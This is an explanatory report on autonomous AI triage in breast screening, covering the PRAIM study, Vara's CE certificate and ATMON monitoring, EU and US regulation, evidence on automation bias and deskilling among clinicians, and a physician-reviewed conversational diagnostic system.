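Between July 2021 and February 2023, 463,094 women attended the 12 German sites in PRAIM, a study of breast screening software made by the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read all of them. In September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate that allows its software to report clearly normal exams without a radiologist. PRAIM did not test this use, so the safety case depends heavily on ATMON, a system Vara built to monitor the software.

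### Normal tags and safety-net alerts

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the sites kept the German programme's usual double reading, and a consensus conference discussed any exam that either reader found suspicious. For each exam, the 119 radiologists could choose between an ordinary image viewer and Vara's, which showed the AI's results. The researchers put an exam in the AI group if at least one reader used Vara's viewer. After excluding 1,276 women with missing data or cancellations, they had 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. In 59% of the AI group's exams, only one reader used the AI.

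Vara's viewer tagged the least suspicious exams as normal in the list of cases waiting for a reader, so radiologists saw the tag before they looked at the images. The most suspicious exams had a safety net. If the radiologist judged one of them to be normal, the viewer showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Exams in between had neither a tag nor a safety net. The researchers had set the thresholds on older German exams, aiming to tag about 60% as normal and apply the safety net to 1.5%. The safety net should cause less automation bias than the tag, because radiologists form an opinion before they see the alert.

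The software tagged 56.7% of all exams as normal. It also scored the control group's exams, so it is possible to compare what readers found in tagged exams with and without the AI viewer.

| Exams tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number (share of the group) | 154,891 (59.4%) | 107,164 (53.3%) |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
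| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

Readers still sent about one in 20 tagged exams to a conference. Across both groups, they found 45 cancers among the tagged exams, or about one in 5,800. They made 68 recalls for each of these cancers, compared with about seven per cancer in the whole study. Letting the software clear such exams would therefore spare many healthy women a recall.

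Among exams that the software tagged as normal, readers found cancer a little over half as often in the AI group as in the control group. They may have looked less carefully at these exams, but they recalled slightly more of the women, which does not suggest that they simply accepted the tag. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were so few cancers, or to other differences between the groups, because the researchers did not assign exams at random.

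The safety net had a clearer effect. In the AI group, radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 exams that they had judged normal, and changed their minds about 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers count all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, although the other reader might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

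### How radiologists' choices biased the comparison

The normal tag was visible in the worklist, so it influenced which viewer radiologists chose. Some read all the tagged exams in Vara's viewer, which could present them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason to switch was that, for part of the study, Vara's viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once. Another was that a consensus conference ran more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same software. The control group therefore ended up with a larger share of suspicious exams, and would have had more cancers even if the AI made no difference.

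The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. They used overlap weighting, which weights each exam read with AI by the estimated probability that it would have been read without AI, and vice versa. They estimated these probabilities for each pair of readers, separately for tagged and untagged exams. If a pair used Vara's viewer for 80 of 100 tagged exams, each of those 80 counts as 0.2 of an exam and each of the other 20 counts as 0.8, so the pair contributes the equivalent of 16 exams to each group. Pairs who always or never used the AI have almost no effect on the result.

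| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had a 17.6% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Its recall rate was 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The detection result held up when the researchers adjusted for individual readers instead of pairs, and when they added women's age, breast density and screening history. In a placebo analysis, where the AI should have had no effect, the difference was only 0.8%.

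The recall result depends more on the adjustment, which changed the recall rate from 16% above the control group's to slightly below it. Presumably the pairs who recalled the most women also used the AI more often. The adjustment is designed to correct for that, but the finding that AI did not raise recalls depends on how reliable the statistical model is.

About 60% of the additional cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant. The 204 cancers diagnosed after safety-net alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the gain of one per 1,000. PRAIM is therefore stronger evidence for the alerts than for the normal tag, which is the feature that autonomous reporting extends.

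### From a modelled scenario to a certificate

The PRAIM team modeled autonomous reporting by recalculating the results as if nobody had read the tagged exams. Readings fell by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group. Reading time would have fallen by less, about 43%, because radiologists spent an average of only 39 seconds on tagged exams, compared with 67 seconds on the others.

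In the AI group, the modelled service missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers, all of which radiologists had found in tagged exams. The model could not count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Like the earlier simulations, it also assumed that readers would do just as well on the remaining exams, where cancer would be more than twice as common.

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that it had received CE certification under the EU's Medical Device Regulation for what it calls autonomous triage. A CE mark allows a company to sell a device throughout the EU. Vara's software is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. The certificate covers organised screening, not the diagnosis of women with symptoms. The software may report alone any exam that it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read every other exam.

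The words "at least one" could make a large difference to workload. Vara already had a CE mark for its software as an independent second reader, and a programme might want to use both functions. If the software cleared 57% of exams and two radiologists read the rest, readings by radiologists would fall by 57%. If one radiologist and the software read the rest, they would fall by 78%. PRAIM tested neither arrangement, since two radiologists read every exam.

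The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* makes the same criticism, that PRAIM measured a different use from the one now approved. It adds that this does not make the certificate unsound, because a notified body (an organisation authorised to assess devices under EU law) reviewed the product. Vara has not named the body. Vara funded PRAIM, according to MedTech Dive, and the company's chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote the PRAIM paper.

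Vara says that programmes across Europe can now use autonomous triage if their national guidelines allow it, but it has not named one that does. In Germany, a binding national guideline provides for two independent readings, so sites there cannot simply switch to autonomous triage. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote in a post on the day of the announcement that programmes would not adopt it immediately and were not meant to. He expects the certificate to give guideline writers something to consider and to make larger studies possible. Neither The Next Web nor MedTech Dive quoted a radiologist's reaction.

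QuaMaDi, a breast diagnosis programme in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, has taken a smaller step, in which a radiologist still sees every image. Since July 2025, its physicians have been able to use AI alongside their usual double reading. Bettina Schultz, who chairs the state's association of statutory health insurance physicians, said the second physician's reading can be dropped if the AI and the first radiologist both classify a case as normal (Werner, 2025, *Künftig wirft auch die KI einen Blick darauf*).

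### Earlier devices for eyes and chests

Autonomous diagnosis began earlier in other fields. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the result. The Next Web calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in medicine. IDx-DR works in primary care, where there may be no eye specialist to read the photographs, whereas Vara's product would take over exams that two radiologists already read.

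Software from Oxipit, which the imaging firm Sectra has acquired, is a closer parallel because it removes normal chest exams from radiologists' worklists. *AI in Practice*, a webinar announcement from the imaging informatics society SIIM, says the software does this "without adding risk" but offers no evidence for that claim and doesn't give the share of exams cleared. The share matters because a device that clears only the most obviously normal tenth of exams has far fewer chances to miss disease than one that clears more than half.

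### What ATMON can notice, and how soon

ATMON sets an operating point for each site, then tracks changes in mammography machines, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside fixed limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Muff compares this to an aircraft's autopilot, which handles long, stable stretches while pilots take over for landings and emergencies.

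Vara points to its monitoring in response to the objection that exams no human reads have no oversight. The company argues that even the best model can perform differently outside a study, so safety depends on noticing when that happens. It says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019 and could not have obtained the certificate without this experience. A problem with Google's software in London gives this argument some support. The software flagged far too many women, and the fault showed up in the share of exams flagged long before anyone knew which women had cancer.

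Monitoring can detect that kind of fault quickly. The median PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, or 470 a week. That is enough to estimate the weekly share tagged normal to within about 4.5 percentage points, so a jump from 57% to 67% after a change of machine would be obvious within days.

A change in the cancer detection rate takes much longer to spot. At 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the same site finds about 12 or 13 a month. If the software began clearing a fifth of the cancers the site normally finds, the shortfall would take about eight months to exceed two standard deviations, a common threshold for telling a real change from chance. A loss of one tenth would take more than two and a half years. Checking these figures daily with ATMON would not reveal the drop any sooner, although ATMON could combine data from sites that share a machine or a software version.

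Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* mentions adjustable thresholds and quarterly reviews of outcomes. In its announcements, Vara does not say how far a signal must move before ATMON intervenes, or how often ATMON has returned a site to full reading. Health services would need both figures to judge whether the limits are strict enough.

Returning to full reading also requires radiologists with the time to do it. Double reading 2,000 exams a month takes 4,000 readings. If the software cleared 57% of the exams and two radiologists read each of the rest, the site would need only about 1,700 readings, and returning to full reading would multiply the work by 2.3. If one radiologist read each of the rest, the work would increase more than fourfold. Screening services adopt autonomous triage because they are short of radiologists, so unless they keep some in reserve, results will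 be late whenever ATMON intervenes. The reserve radiologists would also need to stay in practice, a problem that affects every use of AI alongside clinicians.

### How many cleared exams a service would have to re-read

A service can look for missed cancers directly by having radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared exams. If a share *p* of cleared exams contain a cancer, the chance of finding none in *n* re-read exams is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence:

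*upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n*

To show that the software misses fewer than one cancer per 1,000 cleared exams, radiologists would have to re-read 3,000 cleared exams without finding a cancer. That limit is still loose, because with 57% of exams cleared, one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared exams would equal about 9% of the cancers that the German programme finds at screening.

| Limit to demonstrate, per 1,000 cleared exams | As a share of cancers found at screening | Clean re-readings needed | If re-readers find only half of the cancers | Time for one site that re-reads a tenth of cleared exams |
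|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 2.2 years |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 6,000 | 12,000 | 4.4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 22 years |

The last column assumes a site that screens 2,000 women a month and re-readers who never miss a cancer. Real re-readers would miss some, especially since the cancers that software misses tend to be subtle, as they were in AITIC. If re-readers find only half the cancers, the service needs twice as many re-readings for the same assurance.

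Safe software could also fail such an audit. If the true rate were 0.5 per 1,000, half the permitted limit, perfect readers would still find at least one cancer in 3,000 re-readings 78% of the time. Finding one would not prove that the software exceeded the limit, but the service would need about 4,700 re-readings in total, with no further cancers, to show that it didn't.

Pooling sites makes the audit faster. Vara says German sites use its software for more than 250,000 screenings a month. If the software cleared 57% of them and radiologists re-read a tenth of those, they would finish 3,000 in less than a week. But a site with 2,000 screenings a month would contribute only about 24 of the 3,000, so a fault confined to that site could easily go unnoticed. An average across sites isn't enough, because accuracy can differ between them. In the Swiss study, another product missed many more cancers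 on one make of machine.

PRAIM is by far the largest test of Vara's normal tag. Two radiologists read each of the 262,055 tagged exams and found 45 cancers, which is 0.17 per 1,000 exams and 1.6% of the cancers found in the study. This is good evidence that the software rarely tags an exam as normal when radiologists would have found cancer. But the evidence applies to the versions in use at the time, and Vara updated the AI models three times during the 20-month study. The company has not said whether the certified system clears the same share of exams as the tag did.

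Interval cancers can reveal errors that re-readers also miss, but they take up to two years to appear after a normal screen. The PRAIM team expected to need two to three years of follow-up, and Vara's announcements of the certificate give no interval cancer figures.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices such as Vara's as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, stop the system, and override its output "in any particular situation". The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the company can build them into the product or specify them for the user to put in place.

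Article 14 does not require a person to check every result. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification (recognizing individuals at a distance), and even then it allows exceptions. The law therefore seems to allow autonomous triage under monitoring. But ATMON is software, and the Act requires oversight by "natural persons", so a service would still need staff who understand its alarms and have the authority to act on them. It's less clear how anyone could override the result for a woman whose mammogram nobody has seen. A service could at least let staff send an exam to a radiologist, for instance when a woman mentions a lump.

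These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies them to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Vara correctly writes in its press release that the Act "will require" human oversight, but Muff describes this in a post as a current requirement.

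Devices already on the market by August 2028 come under the Act only if the company significantly changes their design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include software sold to publicly run screening services, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The rules may change again before then. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission has proposed making medical device law the main framework for such products. Until the new duties begin, Vara's certificate falls under device law, and national screening guidelines determine whether anyone may use the system.

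### The position in the United States

American rules leave less room for a similar product. Federal standards provide for qualified physicians to interpret mammograms, and US triage software only reorders the queue. The stated use of MammoSightAI, for example, as reproduced by Innolitics, leaves the radiologist responsible for reviewing each exam. The FDA's decision on IDx-DR shows that it can accept autonomous diagnosis, but a company that wanted to report mammograms without a physician would have to satisfy the mammography standards as well as device law.

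Before Vara obtained its certificate, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America opposed autonomous AI in a letter to the FDA, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They argued that sufficient safety was "a long way off". They wanted such software to be able to use the available context and detect findings other than its target, as a physician can. They also asked for stricter testing and for surveillance throughout a product's life. ATMON provides some of that surveillance, but monitoring a site's detection rate can't supply the context that a radiologist might have noticed in an individual exam.

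## Whether clinicians stay attentive and skilled beside AI

Vara's certificate lets software report some mammograms with no reader, but in most services a clinician still looks at each case and can overrule the software. This protects patients only if the clinician notices the software's errors. In an experiment led from the University of Cologne, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A study of colonoscopy in Poland suggested that doctors who get used to AI may also find less when they work without it, but later studies have not confirmed this.

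### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the images look. For each mammogram, the radiologists also saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

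| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced. The least experienced group was also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

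The radiologists saw every case, so the share of errors they caught was the figure in the last column, 20% to 46%. These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. Dratsch and colleagues compared images that had right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so part of the gap could arise if the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest. A rating also counted as wrong if it was off by one category, which would not always change a woman's care. On the other hand, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave readers more chances to become suspicious than they would have with software that seldom made mistakes.

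*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

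Experience therefore seems to protect readers fairly well against false alarms, where they can examine the marked spot and dismiss it. A falsely low score, which gives them nothing in particular to examine, is the more dangerous error in triage.

AI can also make readers more confident without making them look at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they revised their opinions after seeing AI output. Those who changed a BI-RADS category gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A service should therefore not treat a reader's confidence as evidence that they checked the image carefully.

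### Fewer growths found in Polish colonoscopies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies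 at each centre after the introduction. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

| Period | AI on | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly have AI support become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

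The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret, because doctors using AI also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before the software was introduced, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become less attentive, with the software making up for about half of the resulting drop in detection. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the AI may have raised detection a little, as it does in most trials.

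If the doctors did become less attentive, trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit. Many of these trials compare AI-assisted colonoscopies with unassisted ones done by doctors who use AI at other times. Budzyń and colleagues point out that these doctors might perform worse without AI than doctors who have never used it.

### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI software arrived. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload, not the AI, could have lowered detection.

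However, the total workload may not have doubled, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies and the extra ones partly replaced screening. A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, but also included more men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

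The fall was also largest at the centre that started with the highest detection rate, where the rate dropped 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. This could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result is followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing has changed. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The rate of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed about the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so if doctors did overlook more growths, most of those were probably less dangerous.

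### What Norwegian and Japanese doctors did without AI

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

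| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, at least for larger polyps. The trial did not count smaller polyps, which may account for much of the Polish decline.

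The two results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. That is only partly reassuring for a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the software was off or failed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case removing it would have affected them little.

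In a study from Japan that most closely matches the Polish arrangement, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team says studies of this question differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow a firm conclusion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reached a similar view after reviewing the wider evidence on harm from relying on AI.

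There is good evidence that AI helps while it is in use. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites that did not. An editorial published with the study warned that trainees could rely on AI too heavily, and that it could hide gaps in their skill until someone removed it.

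### How the frequency of cancer changes reading

Disease is more common among the exams that triage leaves for clinicians. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested an extreme case in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Three Swedish breast radiologists read 758 old screening exams without knowing that half were from women who had cancer. They read all the exams without AI, then again at least six weeks later with AI scores and marks, and held the usual consensus discussions both times.

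| Reading | Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, other radiologists | 232 | 6 |
| List with 50% cancer, no AI | 307 | 124 |
| List with 50% cancer, with AI | 284 | 53 |

The radiologists recalled 75 more women with cancer and 118 more healthy women than the original screening had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. The AI, whose threshold suited ordinary screening, then partly reversed this shift. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it.

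The comparison with the original screening is imperfect because different radiologists did the original readings, had access to women's symptoms and biopsy histories, and made decisions that affected real patients. A radiologist in an experiment can recall a healthy woman without harming her. The share of exams with cancer after triage is also far below 50%. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 exams with the top score, and in AITIC they found it in one of every 50 exams that the software left for them. Triage would probably shift readers in the same direction, but by much less.

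If so, triage helps readers notice cancers in the exams they read but also leads to more false alarms. This could explain some of the extra recalls in AITIC, although recalls had risen similarly at the same unit when it introduced AI support without triage.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists reading a pile of low-risk exams to recall fewer healthy women but miss more cancers. A MASAI radiologist who read 5,000 exams with scores of 1 to 7 would have found about one cancer. Fatigue over a long session may add to the problem, as the 1997 mammography study suggested. Trust in the software may also add to it, and is one possible reason PRAIM radiologists who could see the normal tag found fewer cancers in tagged exams. None of these studies separates the effect of cancer's rarity from the effects of fatigue and trust in the score.

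A service that keeps one reader for its low-risk exams may therefore get less protection than it expects. It could hide the scores and mix these exams with the others, so that readers can't tell which exams are low-risk. But readers would then lose the hint from a high score, unless the software showed the score after their first judgement.

### The dispute over the clinician as safeguard

Regulators often rely on a clinician to review what AI produces. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026). But Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (JAMA, 2024) that human vigilance alone is too unreliable to keep medical AI safe.

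Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the specialist overrules it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. The specialist formally has the last word, but agreeing with the AI is easier and safer for them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that this form of oversight moves responsibility for safe AI from developers to doctors.

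*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., The Lancet, 2026) calls such oversight symbolic because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to a cursory approval. It adds that clinicians in many poorer countries already have too many patients for constant review to be realistic.

The critics disagree on a remedy. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), argues that physicians are poorly prepared to oversee AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants hospitals to give clinicians a clear and limited role for now. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test whether AI works safely with little supervision, and experts to audit random samples of its results. Abulibdeh and colleagues instead want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and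 want the organisations that build and deploy those systems to be liable.

Price's approach would favour products like Vara's, provided the audits were large enough to find rare errors. Clearing exams without a reader would be more honest than keeping one who never disagrees with the AI, but patients would lose whatever that reader would have caught.

Defenders of clinical review reply that clinicians know things about the patient that the software does not. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for prostate scans in which radiologists can use such information to confirm, change or reject the AI's assessment. In breast screening, GEMINI's senior readers could consult a woman's earlier mammograms, but the software could not. Many patients also want a doctor involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) cites an international survey in which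 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for the doctor doing the endoscopy to oversee the AI.

According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen agree that a clinician's presence is not enough, but argue that human judgement can protect patients. For that, clinicians must understand the system and have enough time to check its results, the authority to disagree with it, and a practical way to step in. The hospital has to provide these conditions when it buys, installs and runs the system, instead of relying on each clinician to stay vigilant.

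### The two studies and the four conditions

The Cologne experiment supports the critics on automation bias. The radiologists could enter any category, so they had the authority and the practical ability to correct the AI, yet they got most of the wrongly labelled images wrong. Time pressure was probably not the main cause, since no patients were waiting.

They lacked knowledge of the system. After ten correct suggestions, they had no way of knowing that nearly a third of the rest would be wrong. Telling clinicians how often a system fails, and on which images, might help, but general training in AI seems not to be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which the AI's errors still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

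But the most experienced radiologists rated nearly half of those images correctly, so "symbolic" is too strong a word for what they did. The experiment was also a poor test of the defenders' main argument, because knowledge of the patient probably helps less in rating an image than in deciding whether someone needs a biopsy or a drug.

The Polish study observed doctors working without AI, so it does not directly test how well they review AI output. It still matters because clinicians can contradict software only if they can make the diagnosis themselves. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, a hospital could meet all four conditions and its doctors could still catch fewer errors each year. The Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that a lasting loss is less likely, but neither study measured how well doctors spot AI errors.

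Neither study can settle who should be responsible when review fails. Still, it would be hard to justify holding an inexperienced radiologist solely liable for errors that such radiologists miss four times out of five. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes making developers responsible for the system's stated limits and its updates, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and clinicians for applying the output to the patient.

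Removing all responsibility from clinicians could lead them to rely too much on AI. In Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each AI output, and says that users who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias. But as the thyroid example illustrates, accountability can increase this bias if doctors have to justify only decisions that overrule the AI. A hospital could avoid this by also asking doctors for their reasons in a sample of cases where they agreed with the AI.

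### Ways to check that reviewers are paying attention

A service can test its readers by adding old exams to the ordinary worklist. Each would have a known diagnosis that the software got wrong, such as a cancer it gave a low score. The service would count how often readers corrected the error and remove the exams before anyone sent a letter. The Cologne experiment was in effect such a test, and it found large differences between readers when the software was wrong, which their results on correct suggestions would not have shown.

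To reliably detect a fall in a reader's catch rate from 80% to 60%, a service would need about 80 inserted errors in each period it compared. It would need about 290 to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. For a radiologist who reads 5,000 exams a year, 30 of them with cancer, 80 test cases would add only 1.6% to the work, but cancer would appear in one exam in 46 instead of one in 167. The Swedish experiment suggests that this might make the reader more alert but also quicker to recall healthy women, so a service that uses test cases should watch its recall rate. Pooling results from several readers would reduce the number of test cases each one needs, but it would also hide an individual who has stopped checking.

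Clinicians can also record an opinion before they see the AI's output. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, note that radiologists in MASAI could see the software's score from the start but its marks only after they had read the exam. In PRAIM, radiologists saw the safety-net alerts only after their own reading. Recording an opinion first shows when clinicians later defer to the AI, though it does not prevent them from doing so.

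Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could build such a record by comparing their two reading sessions. In the session with AI, the first and second readers together reversed 168 of their earlier decisions to flag an exam, and 57 of those exams (34%) came from women with cancer. The readers changed their minds more often when the signs of cancer were subtle. In ordinary screening, far fewer of the reversed decisions would involve women with cancer, so a screening service would need long follow-up to learn whether the reversals did more good than harm.

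Hospitals can check whether clinicians have kept their own skills by measuring their performance without AI. The Polish centres had AI-free days throughout, and detection on those days was still lower than before AI was introduced, so such days may be more useful for measuring a loss of skill than for preventing it. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to reliably pick up a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, while the Polish doctors had averaged 42 each in the three months before AI. A hospital could therefore check its staff as a group within a few months, but would need years of data to judge one doctor.

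Patients seen during these periods also lose the benefit of AI. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 on days without it. A hospital could limit this loss by running short AI-free periods at random times, and could also use them to practise working without the software in case it fails.

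## AI consultations that a physician signs off

Most of the systems described so far score an image. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can ask a patient about symptoms, propose diagnoses and draft a treatment plan for a physician to approve. When Google tested this arrangement with actors playing patients, the physician's review took about 60% as long as a full consultation, but the physician's edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better. In Nairobi, a language model instead checked the work of clinicians who saw the patients themselves. These clinicians made fewer errors but spent longer on each visit.

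Patients in England sent general practices 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026). The evidence for AI triage in general practice is much thinner than for AI in mammography. The paper cites a review in which none of the 22 AI triage studies used real patient data from routine general practice.

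### An interview that ends without a diagnosis

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with guardrails. This version must not give patients a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment for their particular case, and leaves those decisions to a physician.

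The system first asks about symptoms and medical history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections. A second AI component checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it.

After the interview, the system writes a note in a standard medical format, covering what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads the note alongside the full transcript, edits the note, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

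In one test, an actor playing a woman with a stomach ulcer described burning pain and nausea. She mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding, only after the system summarised the conversation and asked whether it had missed anything. A physician who reads the case afterwards depends on the information the interview collects.

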